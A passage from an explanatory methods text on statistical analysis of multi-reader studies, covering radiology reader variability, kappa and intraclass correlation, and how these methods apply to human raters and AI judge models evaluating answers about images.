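Here *i* is the treatment (the rubric) and *j* is the reader (the rater). μ is the overall average AUC, and τ_i is how much rubric *i* raises or lowers the average rater's AUC. R_j is how much better or worse rater *j* is than other raters under both rubrics. Some raters gain more from the new rubric than others, and the treatment-by-reader interaction, (τR)_ij, is how much rubric *i*'s effect on rater *j* differs from its average effect. The error, ε_ij, covers chance in which answers the study sampled and the rater's inconsistency from one occasion to the next. The model works equally well with pairwise accuracy or another performance measure in place of AUC.

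The rubric effect τ_i is fixed, because the investigator cares about these two rubrics in particular. The other three effects are random, with variances σ²_R, σ²_TR and σ²_ε. What sets the model apart from a textbook analysis of variance is that the errors are correlated. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, define three covariances:

| Covariance | Which two AUCs | Why their errors are correlated |
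|---|---|---|
| Cov1 | Same rater, different rubrics | This rater finds some of the sampled answers unusually hard under either rubric |
| Cov2 | Different raters, same rubric | Some of the sampled answers are unusually hard for everyone who uses this rubric |
| Cov3 | Different raters, different rubrics | Some of the sampled answers are unusually hard for everyone under either rubric |

Cov1 and Cov2 should each be at least as large as Cov3, because the AUCs they describe have more in common. The model uses one value of each covariance for the whole panel, so it assumes that every pair of raters is equally similar.

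The variance of the difference between rubrics follows from these definitions. Take one rater's gain, the AUC under the new rubric minus the AUC under the old one. The terms μ and R_j appear in both AUCs and cancel out, so a rater who is generally good or bad doesn't affect the comparison. What remains, apart from the true effect of the rubric, is the interaction and the error under each rubric. The variance of the gain is therefore 2σ²_TR + 2(σ²_ε − Cov1). Any two raters' gains have a covariance of 2(Cov2 − Cov3). Averaging over *r* raters gives:

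variance of the difference = (2/r) [σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

Cov1 reduces the variance, while Cov2 − Cov3 increases it. For example, if the 200 answers happen to include many that are easy under the new rubric but not under the old one, every rater's gain will be too large, and averaging over more raters will not remove the error.

### The F test and its degrees of freedom

To test whether the treatments differ at all, the investigator computes:

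F = MS(T) / [MS(TR) + r × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)]

With two treatments, MS(T) is r/2 times the squared difference between the average AUCs, and MS(TR) is half the variance of the readers' individual gains. F is then the square of the difference between the average AUCs, divided by the estimated variance of that difference. The maximum prevents a negative denominator when the estimate of Cov2 − Cov3 is negative by chance.

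The p-value also depends on the denominator's degrees of freedom, which reflect how precisely the denominator is estimated. For *t* treatments and *r* readers, Obuchowski and Rockette used (t − 1)(r − 1), which is 4 for two treatments and five readers. This made the test far too cautious. In *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, another chapter from the same online book, Chakraborty recalls simulating 2,000 studies in which the treatments did not differ. At the 5% level, about 100 of them should have shown a significant difference by chance, but none did under the original test.

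Hillis's replacement is:

df = [MS(TR) + r × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)]² / {MS(TR)² / [(t − 1)(r − 1)]}

In the denominator, only MS(TR) is estimated from a handful of readers. The covariances are estimated from all the cases, so they are usually more precise. The original formula for the degrees of freedom ignored this difference, and Hillis's formula accounts for it. In simulated studies, tests using Hillis's formula found false differences 5% of the time, as they should.

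### A worked example with five raters

Suppose the rubric study has σ²_TR = 0.0004, σ²_ε = 0.0010, Cov1 = 0.0005, Cov2 = 0.0004 and Cov3 = 0.0003. These values are invented. The variance of the difference is:

(2/5) [0.0004 + 0.0010 − 0.0005 + 4 × 0.0001] = 0.00052

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.023. Hillis's formula, with the expected value of 0.0008 for MS(TR), gives 10.6 degrees of freedom instead of 4. The 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.04 runs from about −0.01 to 0.09, so the new rubric may not help.

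The obvious remedy is to collect more answers. Hillis and Schartz treat the error variance and the covariances as shrinking in proportion to the number of cases, while σ²_TR stays the same, because more answers do not make the raters respond more alike to the rubric. The standard errors with five raters are:

| | 200 answers | 2,000 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters random | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
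| Raters fixed | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0 |

With random raters, rating ten times as many answers reduces the standard error by about 40%, and adding more answers after that hardly helps. The confidence interval shrinks even less, from ±0.050 to ±0.036, because the degrees of freedom fall from 10.6 to 5. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only five raters. Even an unlimited number of raters judging the original 200 answers would leave a standard error of 0.014.

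The second row drops σ²_TR from the formula. This gives the right standard error if the investigator only wants to know how these five raters would do on other answers. The interval is then 0.04 ± 0.037, which excludes zero. So the same data can show that the new rubric helps these five raters without showing that it helps raters in general. Cai and colleagues' intervals for JUPE are also fixed-reader intervals.

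The size of σ²_TR is easier to judge when expressed as differences between raters. It equals half the variance of the raters' true gains, which are the gains they would show over an unlimited number of answers. If σ²_TR is 0.0004, the standard deviation of those gains is 0.028. With an average true gain of 0.04, about 95% of raters have true gains between −0.015 and 0.095, and about one in 13 does worse with the new rubric.

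An ordinary paired t-test on the five raters' gains would instead give a standard error of about 0.018. The test treats the 200 answers as fixed, so it leaves out the chance variation from sampling them, which affects all five raters. Its result applies only to other raters judging these same answers.

Real data can be just as sensitive to these choices. *MRMCaov* (Smith, Hillis and Pesce, 2023), software for this kind of analysis, includes a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two types of MRI from 114 patients. The average AUC was 0.897 with the first type and 0.941 with the second. The p-value for this difference is 0.051 with both readers and cases treated as random, 0.042 with cases fixed and 0.019 with readers fixed. One radiologist's AUC was 0.100 higher with the second type, while the other four gained between 0.018 and 0.047. With only five readers,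 it is hard to tell how unusual that radiologist is. The method of calculating the AUC affects the p-value even more. When Smith and colleagues fitted smooth ROC curves to the same ratings, the difference was 0.041 and the p-value was 0.13.

In that study σ²_TR was about 0.0002 and σ²_ε about 0.0008, so the invented values are realistic in size for radiology. But they may be quite wrong for people or models judging answers about images, since nobody seems to have published estimates for them.

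### Pseudovalues or direct modeling

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz took another route to the same test. Their difficulty was that a study with five readers, two treatments and 200 cases gives only ten AUCs, which is very little to analyze. They got more numbers by removing one case at a time and recalculating each AUC, a technique called the jackknife. If there are *c* cases, the *pseudovalue* for case *k* is:

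Y_ijk = c × AUC_ij − (c − 1) × AUC_ij(without case k)

For example, suppose a reader's AUC on 100 cases is 0.800. If removing one case raises it to 0.803, that case was pulling the AUC down, and its pseudovalue is 80 − 79.497, or about 0.50. If removing a different case lowers the AUC from 0.800 to 0.799, that case's pseudovalue is about 0.90. Each reader now has a pseudovalue for each case under each treatment, so the ten AUCs become 2,000 pseudovalues. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz analyzed these with a conventional analysis of variance, as though each were a separate observation.

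Statisticians objected that pseudovalues are not independent observations, because each one depends on the reader's ratings of the whole set of cases. The pseudovalue method nevertheless performs well in simulations. *Software Background*, from the University of Iowa laboratory that distributes programs for both methods, recommends Obuchowski and Rockette's method. Their method models the AUCs directly, which makes its parameters easier to interpret, and it can estimate covariances by means other than the jackknife.

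The objection does not apply to pairwise accuracy, because the jackknife pseudovalues are the original verdicts, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 70 of 100 preference pairs. Without one of the pairs it got right, its accuracy is 69/99, and the pseudovalue is 70 − 69 = 1. Without one it got wrong, its accuracy is 70/99, and the pseudovalue is 70 − 70 = 0. Hillis explains that a conventional mixed model, with readers and patients as random effects, cannot handle most reader studies because the performance measure is not defined for a single case. An AUC, for example, is calculated from the whole set of cases. Pairwise accuracy is an average of results on single pairs, so an investigator who uses it can fit a conventional mixed model to the verdicts.

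### Are judge models a random sample of anything?

Random-reader analysis makes sense only if the readers in the study represent a wider population. Radiologists clearly belong to one, but there is no obvious population behind a panel of GPT-5, two Gemini models and a Qwen model. A standard error that allows for "other readers" may then not refer to any identifiable group. How serious this is depends on what the investigator counts as a reader.

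Generalizing beyond the raters studied is least difficult when the raters are human. Radiologists in reader studies are seldom drawn at random from all radiologists either, so generalizing from them already depends on judging that others are similar. Hillis and Schartz recommend treating readers as fixed when there are fewer than four. For raters of AI answers, the population is roughly the people whom the same recruiting, training and pay would bring in. Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026) hired professional annotators at $85 an hour for *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. Results from such annotators support conclusions about similar professionals, but provide much less evidence about crowd workers or the users of a product.

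Different models are a harder case because a few companies make most of them, so a large panel can contain many closely related models. *JudgeProfile* (2026) uses 14 judge models, of which five have DeepSeek in their names and three are versions of Gemma. Hu and colleagues used nine models to screen out easy pairs, five from Google and four from two other developers. If models from one developer make similar errors, Cov2 is larger for some pairs of readers than for others, which violates the assumption that every pair of readers is equally similar.

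Models from the same family may not give similar verdicts. On the first 14 cases that *JudgeProfile* lists, Gemma 3 27B agreed with Gemma 4 26B only 6 times, but with DeepSeek V4 Flash 12 times. That is too few cases to draw conclusions about model families, but it is a reason to estimate the correlations between models' verdicts instead of guessing them from who made the models.

Most researchers who compare judge models treat them as fixed, at least implicitly. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges scored responses from five models on two benchmarks, and the judges' average scores differed in all ten tests (each p < 0.001). General harshness, which is part of R_j, cancels out when systems are compared, so these differences don't by themselves undermine comparisons between systems. Any tendency of the judges to favor different systems would remain, but the tests don't show whether this happened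 because each test covered only one responding model.

Harshness does matter when one judge replaces another. In *GIM* (2026), the most lenient of five judges differed from the strictest by 1.10 logits, which is the difference between a 50% and a 75% chance of passing. Estimating each judge's leniency and subtracting it gave nearly the same results with any of the five. The paper states that this covers only those five judges, and that a sixth would have to score the questions before it could be used in the same way.

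Treating the panel of judges as fixed, and reporting the difference between treatments for each judge separately, is more defensible than treating the models as random. The spread among current judges does give a developer who will replace the judge next year some evidence about whether today's conclusion will hold. But next year's judge will not be a random draw from this year's models. It will probably be better at the task, and it may have been trained to avoid faults found in this year's studies. If all the judges favor the same system by similar amounts, readers of the study can decide for themselves how far to extend the result.

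An investigator can create a population of prompt wordings to sample from. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) defines a judge as the combination of the model's weights, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, the program that extracts the verdict and the software that runs the model, so changing any of these makes a new judge. An investigator could write a hundred versions of the instructions by a fixed procedure, draw ten at random, and treat wording as a random factor. The conclusion would then apply to this model with instructions written by that procedure.

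It would not cover other models. Three models with five prompt wordings each cannot be treated as 15 readers, because variation between wordings does not show how much models differ. The analysis needs a separate term for wording. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) similarly uses separate effects for the item, the judge and the way the researchers altered the prompt.

Repeated runs of one model are the only random sample of the four, because the computer draws each output at random from a distribution. The population is narrow, though, consisting only of the verdicts this model would give to these instructions at this temperature. The Obuchowski–Rockette model treats variation between runs as part of the error, as it would a radiologist's inconsistency, and counts five runs as one reader. Every run shares the model's preference for one treatment over the other, so the spread between runs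 does not reflect the treatment-by-reader interaction. With σ²_TR at 0.0004, a result from one model has a standard error of at least √(2 × 0.0004) = 0.028 as an estimate for judges in general, however many runs and cases it includes. An analysis that counted runs as readers could report a standard error close to zero.

Running a judge model a second time also lets an investigator measure its inconsistency directly, separately from the effect of which cases were sampled. Radiology studies rarely do this for readers because doctors would have to read every case again. Without repeat readings, Hillis and Schartz can only put an upper limit on a reader's inconsistency, σ²_ε − Cov1 − (Cov2 − Cov3), which is 0.0004 in the rubric example, or 40% of the error variance.

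### Two verdicts on the same pair

Correlated judgments can be mistaken for independent ones even in a simple benchmark. To deal with judges that favor whichever response comes first, Hu and colleagues show each judge every pair in both orders. They keep the forward and reverse judgments "as independent data points" and say the protocol increases the sample size.

Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results gives a fair measure of accuracy, but the second verdict adds less information than a new pair would, because a judge that misreads the image in one order will often misread it in the other. GPT-5 scored 70.5% on the 1,000 text-to-image pairs. The standard error would be 1.0 percentage point if its 2,000 verdicts were independent, and 1.4 points, the same as with 1,000 verdicts, if the order never affected whether it was right. The variance is (1 + ρ) times what it would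 be if the verdicts were independent, where ρ is the correlation between being right in one order and in the other.

This correlation can also be negative. A judge that always picks the first response is right once and wrong once on every pair. It scores 50% on any set of pairs, so its true standard error is zero, but treating the 2,000 verdicts as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The simple solution in both cases is to average the two verdicts on each pair, giving a score of 0, ½ or 1, and compute the standard error from the 1,000 averages.

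When judges see the same pairs, positive correlation between their results makes comparisons more precise. Suppose two judges are each right about 70% of the time on 1,000 pairs, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 if their results were treated as independent. Checking whether the two judges' error bars overlap ignores this correlation and loses the added precision.

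### Reading order, washout and position bias

Every rater in the rubric study scored the answers with the old rubric first and then scored the same answers with the new one. Practice or memory alone could therefore have produced the gain, and no variance formula can correct for that.

Radiologists reduce this risk by including a washout period between sessions and counterbalancing the treatments (varying which comes first), as Twilt and colleagues did. Haygood, Smith and Sun examined how often investigators take these steps in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (2018). Of 68 published experiments open to memory bias, 22 counterbalanced the treatments, while 15 showed at least one treatment in the same position to every reader. The median gap between sessions was 14 days. In an earlier study they cite, a gap of 50 days was enough to remove all conscious memory of the images,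 but much shorter gaps were not.

A day between reading sessions is clearly too short. In Fink, Römer and colleagues' *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk* (2026), 33 radiologists read ten chest X-rays and, at least 24 hours later, said whether they remembered the patients in a second set. They answered yes for 50% of the patients they had seen and 20% of those they had not, a d' of about 0.8. The second set used later X-rays of the same patients, so memory for identical images may well be stronger. But finding an image familiar biases a study only if the reader also recalls something about the diagnosis.

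Reader studies need counterbalancing even when the washout is long. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, four neuroradiologists looked for bleeding on brain scans in a brightly lit room, then read the same scans in normal dim lighting more than six months later. They probably remembered few of the scans, but all four read in bright light first, so any change in their skill or habits over those months would look like an effect of the lighting.

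Human raters of AI answers can have the same problem. If they score one system's answer about the public restroom today, they will already know how many sinks there are when they score another system's answer tomorrow. Having half the raters score the second system first balances this extra knowledge between the systems. Side-by-side comparison avoids the problem because raters are supposed to consider both answers together.

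A judge model needs no washout if it starts each judgment in a fresh context, because nothing carries over from the previous one. This advantage disappears when developers save money by putting many items into one prompt. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) finds that a judge's rating of an item in such a batch depends on the rating it has just given, and that the start of a batch separately affects ratings. Shuffling the items prevents any one of them from always benefiting, but ratings within a batch remain correlated, and treating them as independent again gives the wrong standard error. Separate calls may also drift over time. The first experiment in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* made its calls on a fixed schedule, so drift could have explained differences between conditions. The researchers then repeated it with a balanced sequence.

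Position bias within a preference pair resembles the order effects in radiology, and the remedy is also counterbalancing. This is much easier with a model, because researchers can give the same judge model a pair in both orders without either judgment affecting the other. A radiologist who has read a scan with an AI aid can't read it again as if for the first time, so the two orders have to go to different radiologists.

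Counterbalancing removes the bias from a judge's average accuracy but not from its individual verdicts. Suppose a judge picks the better response in 90% of pairs when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. Its balanced accuracy is 75%. A developer who labels training data with one call per pair, and always puts the newer system's response first, will get labels that favor the newer system. To avoid this, the developer has to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls, and then discard pairs with conflicting verdicts or count them as ties.

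## Disagreement between readers

The multi-reader multi-case model measures how much readers differ, but not why. Suppose an answer about the public restroom gives the right number of sinks and mirrors but also mentions a hand dryer that isn't there. One rater accepts the answer and another rejects it. Both may doubt that the dryer exists but have different thresholds, with one rejecting answers on suspicion and the other only when certain. They may differ in skill, with one noticing such errors more often than the other. One may be inconsistent, and would have judged the same answer differently last week. Or both may be sure the dryer isn't there but disagree about what makes an answer good, because one thinks a stray error hardly matters if the count is right.

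Clearer instructions, training and extra readings can reduce differences in threshold, skill and consistency, but they don't help if the raters want different things from an answer. In that case, the developer has to decide whose view the labels should reflect.

### Missed films and mammograms

While testing equipment, radiologists discovered how much they disagree. In the 1940s, investigators X-rayed the chests of everyone at a US Veterans' Administration institution on four types of film to find out which best detected tuberculosis. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, analyzed the readings of five specialists. From the same 1,256 full-size films, one reader picked out 50 people with signs of tuberculosis and another picked out 100. The specialists reread these films two or three months later. On his first reading, one of them had missed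 22% of the films he called positive on his second.

The radiologist Henry Garland published a follow-up in 1949. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023) reports that, across these reports, readers disagreed with each other in about 30% of cases and with their own earlier readings in about 20%. The denominator must be closer to the number of suspicious films than to the total in a survey like Yerushalmy's. Two readers who call 50 and 100 of the 1,256 films positive can disagree about at most 150, or 12%. *Why Has Evidence of Error-Filled Diagnostic Medicine Not Led to Changes* (Shore, 2007) reports that the average error rate falls from 30% to about 4% when the sample has the mix of normal and abnormal cases that doctors see in practice.

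Elmore and colleagues (1994) gave ten radiologists the same 150 mammograms, 27 of them from women with breast cancer. Individual radiologists recommended immediate further tests for 74% to 96% of the women with cancer and 11% to 65% of the women without it. For a quarter of the women, at least one radiologist recommended a biopsy while another recommended routine follow-up. That figure counts a woman if any of the 45 possible pairs of radiologists disagreed in this way. Only 3% of the pairwise comparisons had such a conflict.

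Kopans (1994), in *The Accuracy of Mammographic Interpretation*, objected that the study's design had amplified the disagreement. Howard (1994) conceded part of this in a thesis on the same project, *Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management*. Howard acknowledged that the sample contained more difficult cases than ordinary screening does, and that agreement would probably have been higher on a random set of screening mammograms.

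Howard also describes a meeting where eight of the radiologists went over six mammograms that had divided them. One radiologist had called a mammogram normal and was shocked, on seeing it again, to have missed an obvious difference between the breasts. Another had seen the difference and taken it for cancer, which the woman did not have, and a third had seen it and thought it harmless. The same mammogram also showed calcium deposits, and the radiologists agreed on what suspicious deposits look like but not on whether these fitted the description. Howard therefore attributes the disagreement to differences in what the radiologists saw, how they classified it, and how much it took to worry them.

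### Telling thresholds from skill

A national US survey published in 1996 measured thresholds and skill separately. In it, 108 radiologists from 50 randomly chosen accredited mammography centers read the same 79 mammograms. The share of cancers detected varied by at least 40 percentage points between radiologists, and the share of healthy women sent for biopsy by at least 45 points. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, varied by only about 11 points, so much of the disagreement came from differences in threshold. The differences in skill were still substantial, since 11 points is about three times the gain that Twilt and colleagues measured from an AI aid.

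Other data show differences that thresholds can't explain. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely how they interpret diagnostic mammograms* (2008) summarizes a study of 123 radiologists, whose hit rates ranged from 27% to 100%. Hit rates varied substantially even among radiologists with similar false-alarm rates. But the radiologists read different women's mammograms, fewer than 300 each on average, so chance and the mix of patients must account for some of the spread.

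With readers who judge the same cases, d' and c make the comparison easier. In *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing* (2026), three radiologists looked for tuberculosis in the same patients, 55 of whom had it. Their d' and c, calculated from the published rates, are:

| Experience | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
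| 8 years | 72.7% | 17.5% | 1.54 | 0.16 |
| 15 years | 69.1% | 26.2% | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| 22 years | 83.6% | 37.2% | 1.31 | −0.33 |

The most experienced radiologist missed the fewest tuberculosis patients but raised more than twice as many false alarms as the least experienced one, and the two differ mostly in their threshold for calling a case positive. The radiologist with 15 years of experience had higher miss and false-alarm rates than the one with 8, which suggests a difference in skill. The ranking by d' is uncertain, though, because there were only 55 tuberculosis patients.

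Radiologists sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists read 65 lung CT scans twice, calling each normal or abnormal. Three of them changed their verdict on 11 to 15 scans, and the fourth on 21. As expected, the fourth also agreed least with the others, since a reader who can't reproduce their own verdicts can't reliably match anyone else's.

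### Kappa and the prevalence problem

*Percent agreement* is the share of cases on which two readers give the same verdict. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each reader kept the same overall rate of yes and no but gave the verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For graded verdicts, weighted kappa gives partial credit for verdicts that are close but not identical. Elmore and colleagues found a median weighted kappa of 0.47.

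The chance correction makes kappa depend heavily on how common each verdict is. Suppose two raters each judge 100 answers and agree on 90:

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 2 |
| Both say no | 45 | 88 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Chance agreement, p_e | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the balanced set, each rater says yes half the time, so chance agreement (p_e) is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. In the lopsided set, each rater says yes to 7 of the 100 answers, so p_e is 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87, and kappa is 0.03/0.13, or about 0.23.

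Real readings can also show high agreement but a much lower kappa. In *Reproducibility of a protocol for standardized reading of chest X-rays of children*, overall agreement between readers was 91.3%, but kappa was only 0.51. Two readers matched their own earlier verdicts 95.5% and 94.7% of the time, but their kappas were 0.86 and 0.68.

*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between readers using data from 401,682 women in the English breast screening program. Two readers independently decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. At repeat screenings, they agreed on 90.2% of the women who had cancer or developed it by the next screening, and on 97.4% of the rest. Kappa, however, was higher for the first group (0.80) than for the second (0.51). Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa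 is inappropriate when one verdict is rare.

The alternatives to kappa have weaknesses too. One that kappa's critics prefer, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, is twice the percent agreement minus one, so it adds no information to percent agreement. Percent agreement can be high by chance alone when recalls are rare. At repeat screenings, each reader recalled fewer than 4% of women, so two readers recalling women at random at those rates would agree 92.8% of the time. Their actual agreement was 97.2%. The second reader recalled only 61% of the women whom the first reader recalled, which is more informative. Publishing the full two-by-two table lets others calculate all of these figures.

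The prevalence problem can mislead anyone comparing judges across benchmarks. Raters checking answers from a strong model will reject few of them, so their kappa may be low even if they are as careful as raters checking a weak model's answers.

### More raters and numerical scores

*Fleiss's kappa* extends the idea to larger panels. For each case, the investigator calculates the share of rater pairs that agree. If five raters split four to one, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, or 0.6. The average over all cases replaces p_o. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each verdict, pooled over all raters. Different raters can judge different cases, so the method suits crowd work, but pooling the verdicts hides which raters are lenient.

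For numerical scores, the usual statistic is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases:

ICC = σ²_case / (σ²_case + σ²_reader + σ²_error)

σ²_reader is the variance due to some readers scoring higher than others overall, and σ²_error covers everything else. Suppose the three variances are 6, 2 and 2. The intraclass correlation is then 0.60. Another version drops σ²_reader from the denominator, because overall harshness doesn't matter if the scores serve only to rank cases, and gives 0.75. A published intraclass correlation is hard to interpret unless the investigator states which version it is.

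This statistic also depends on the choice of cases. If the answers are all of similar quality, so that σ²_case is 1 instead of 6, the same raters score 0.20. (For measured quantities, Wen and Gallas (2023), in *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs*, instead estimate limits of agreement, which describe how far apart two readings usually are in the original units.)

Agreement can vary widely between questions about the same image, so a single agreement figure for "reading the X-ray" would hide these differences. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* (2025), the intraclass correlation for whether a child's X-ray suggested tuberculosis was 0.29 in one group of patients and 0.31 in another. Among visible findings, it was 0.62 and 0.65 for alveolar opacity, a kind of shadow, but only 0.20 and 0.27 for enlarged lymph nodes.

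### Low agreement between equally skilled raters

None of these statistics separates thresholds from skill. Suppose two raters, each with a d' of 2, judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones and get exactly the same evidence from every answer. One is strict, with a criterion of +1, and the other is lenient, with a criterion of −1.

The strict rater accepts 50 of the 100 right answers and 2 of the 100 wrong ones. The lenient rater accepts 98 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones. They disagree on 96 of the 200 answers and their kappa is 0.22, although each is right 74% of the time. If both moved their thresholds to the midpoint between them, they would give identical verdicts and be right 84% of the time. A developer who saw only the kappa might dismiss two good raters who only needed a common threshold.

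### Human raters of answers about images

There is less evidence about people who rate answers about images than about radiologists. Li and colleagues' annotators had an average kappa of 0.70, which would correspond to 85% agreement if there were two equally common labels. This kappa measures agreement between annotators, not how often the same annotator would repeat a verdict. Figures that dataset builders calculate after filtering, as with *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, are a poor guide to how much raters disagreed beforehand.

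Pooled judgments can form cycles even if every rater is consistent, so the cycles in Yang and colleagues' crowd judgments of videos do not by themselves show that raters were inconsistent. Suppose one rater ranks three videos A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The investigator needs repeated judgments from the same person to tell inconsistency from differences in taste.

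A developer could collect these cheaply by showing each rater some earlier pairs again, with the responses in random order. If a rater repeats 85% of verdicts, 200 repeated pairs would measure that rate with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Raters would need a washout period before the repeats, to make them less likely to remember the pairs. In Howard's study, the washout was five months, and seven of the ten radiologists didn't realize they had seen the mammograms before.

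Differences in taste require another kind of question. *JudgeProfile*, a text-only study, had raters and judge models compare two responses, both overall and on particular qualities, such as detail or clarity. Seven human raters agreed on which response was better overall 62.1% of the time, but on the individual qualities 92.3% of the time. The researchers had picked 21 of the 23 response pairs because models disagreed about them, so the 62.1% is lower than it would be for ordinary pairs.

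Judge models showed the same pattern. For example, 19 of them split 8 to 11 on which of two home workout plans was better, yet all 19 rated the same plan as more specific. They apparently detected the same differences but weighted them differently.

This doesn't explain every disagreement. When two judge models chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 85.9% across all the qualities. So some of the judges were wrong, at least about facts. Raters of answers about images could report separately whether each response describes the image correctly and which response they prefer. For example, if they disagree about how many sinks an image shows, someone has miscounted, but if they agree on the count and still choose different winners, the cause may be taste.

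### Severity, halo and new versions of a judge

Researchers who study exam marking have names for other differences between raters. *Severity* is a rater's tendency to give low scores, and *halo* is the influence of a rater's overall impression on scores for supposedly separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit from August 2026, measured both in 12 judge models that scored student essays. The audit covered only text, but the same tests would work on scores for answers about images.

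On 977 Portuguese essays, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the harshest averaged 189 points below them. Correlation with the human scores, which doesn't measure severity, was between 0.47 and 0.56 for every model. On English essays that two trained people had also marked, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the score range, while the two people differed by 1% or less. The models' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times that of the two people, so the larger gap isn't only a result of comparing 11 models with two people.

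Severity can change many results when a score has to pass a fixed threshold. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh model failed 56% of all essays when the human scores would have passed them. Adjusting the model's scores by their average difference from the human scores on 100 essays reduced this to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% that the human scores would have failed. These errors remained because the adjustment corrects only the average difference, and the model still disagreed with the human scores on particular essays.

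The results on halo are less clear. An initial comparison suggested that the models showed more halo than trained people, but the two groups had scored different essays with different rubrics. When the models scored the same qualities in the same essays as the people, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The audit leaves open whether models show more halo than people, partly because the second comparison was not planned from the start. Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the halo in a test of six models. A developer who asks a judge to score an answer's accuracy, completeness and clarity in one call could try using a separate call for each.

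Updating a model can change its severity as much as switching to another developer's model. All five version changes in the audit shifted the scores, by 19 to 133 points. The largest shift came when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5, and it would have looked like a sudden decline in the students' writing. A developer who updates a judge halfway through a project could similarly mistake the shift for a decline in the system under evaluation. Having both versions score the same 20 essays would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift required about 100 essays.

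### Does agreement mean that the labels are right?

If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and two verdicts on the same case differ, exactly one of them is wrong. The average error rate must therefore be at least half the disagreement rate. The CT radiologist who changed 21 of 65 verdicts made at least 21 errors in 130 readings, or 16%.

Agreement offers no such guarantee. If two raters are each right with probability *a* and make independent errors, the chance that they are right when they agree is:

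a² / [a² + (1 − a)²]

Suppose two raters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. If they agree, their answer is 99% likely to be right when *a* is 0.9, which is why agreement seems so convincing. When *a* is 0.4, it is only 31% likely to be right. Majority voting likewise makes a judge worse on questions it usually gets wrong. Agreement is even weaker evidence when raters share errors. For example, two raters who approve everything agree perfectly, but their ratings don't distinguish good outputs from bad ones.

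In many cases in Quinn and colleagues' data, both readers made the same error. At repeat screenings, the two readers agreed on whether to recall 5,028 women who had cancer or developed it by the next screening. They agreed not to recall 2,464 (49%) of them. Some of these cancers were probably not yet visible, so the readers hadn't necessarily overlooked anything. But anyone who treated their agreement as the truth would have labelled all 2,464 women healthy.

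Agreement between repeated runs of the same judge is even weaker evidence. In the essay audit, nine of the 12 models gave highly reproducible scores from a single call. Yet on three of the four sets of English essays, no model matched a trained person's scores as closely as another trained person did.

Agreement is more useful when the label is meant to record what people prefer. If 70% of a product's users prefer the shorter of two correct answers, the developer wants to know that percentage, and the other 30% are not mistaken. The raters therefore need to resemble the users, and the developer should keep the percentages instead of recording only the more popular answer.

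Agreement can also help when a truth exists but nobody can check it. Yerushalmy compared four types of film without an independent diagnosis, and he didn't want to assume that the usual type was right. Five readers each read four films of each person, one of each type, giving 20 readings per person. He treated the 62 people with at least 11 positive readings as positive, then counted how many of their 310 readings on each type of film were positive. The count was 250 for the full-size film and 259 for each of the other three, so the four types differed little.

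He then checked whether relying on the majority could have biased the results. If one type of film revealed disease that the others couldn't show, several readers would have called that film positive while the person's total stayed below 11 positive readings. He found four such people for the full-size film, but nearly identical cases for the other types, so the rule did not seem to favor any type. Lowering the cutoff to six positive readings gave similar results.

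A developer could compare two rating interfaces in the same way, by having several raters judge the same answers with each and checking how often the verdicts match the majority of all the readings. This works for a comparison because errors that affect both interfaces equally cancel out. It can't show how accurate either interface is, because errors that everyone overlooks aren't counted. It would also penalize an unusually good judge, such as a reward model that correctly flagged the missing hand dryer when most raters didn't.

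## Reference standards and the choice of cases

Investigators choose which labels to treat as true and which cases to keep, and either choice can change a reader's measured accuracy by ten points or more even when the reader's ability stays the same.

### How radiologists establish the truth

For cancer, the usual reference standard is a biopsy examined by a pathologist. Doctors mostly biopsy patients whose scans look suspicious, so a study limited to these patients leaves out many of the cancers that doctors overlooked, which makes radiologists' hit rates look too high. Follow-up partly fills the gap, as in Twilt and colleagues' prostate study. But if a tumor turns up years later, nobody knows for certain whether it was there on the original scan.

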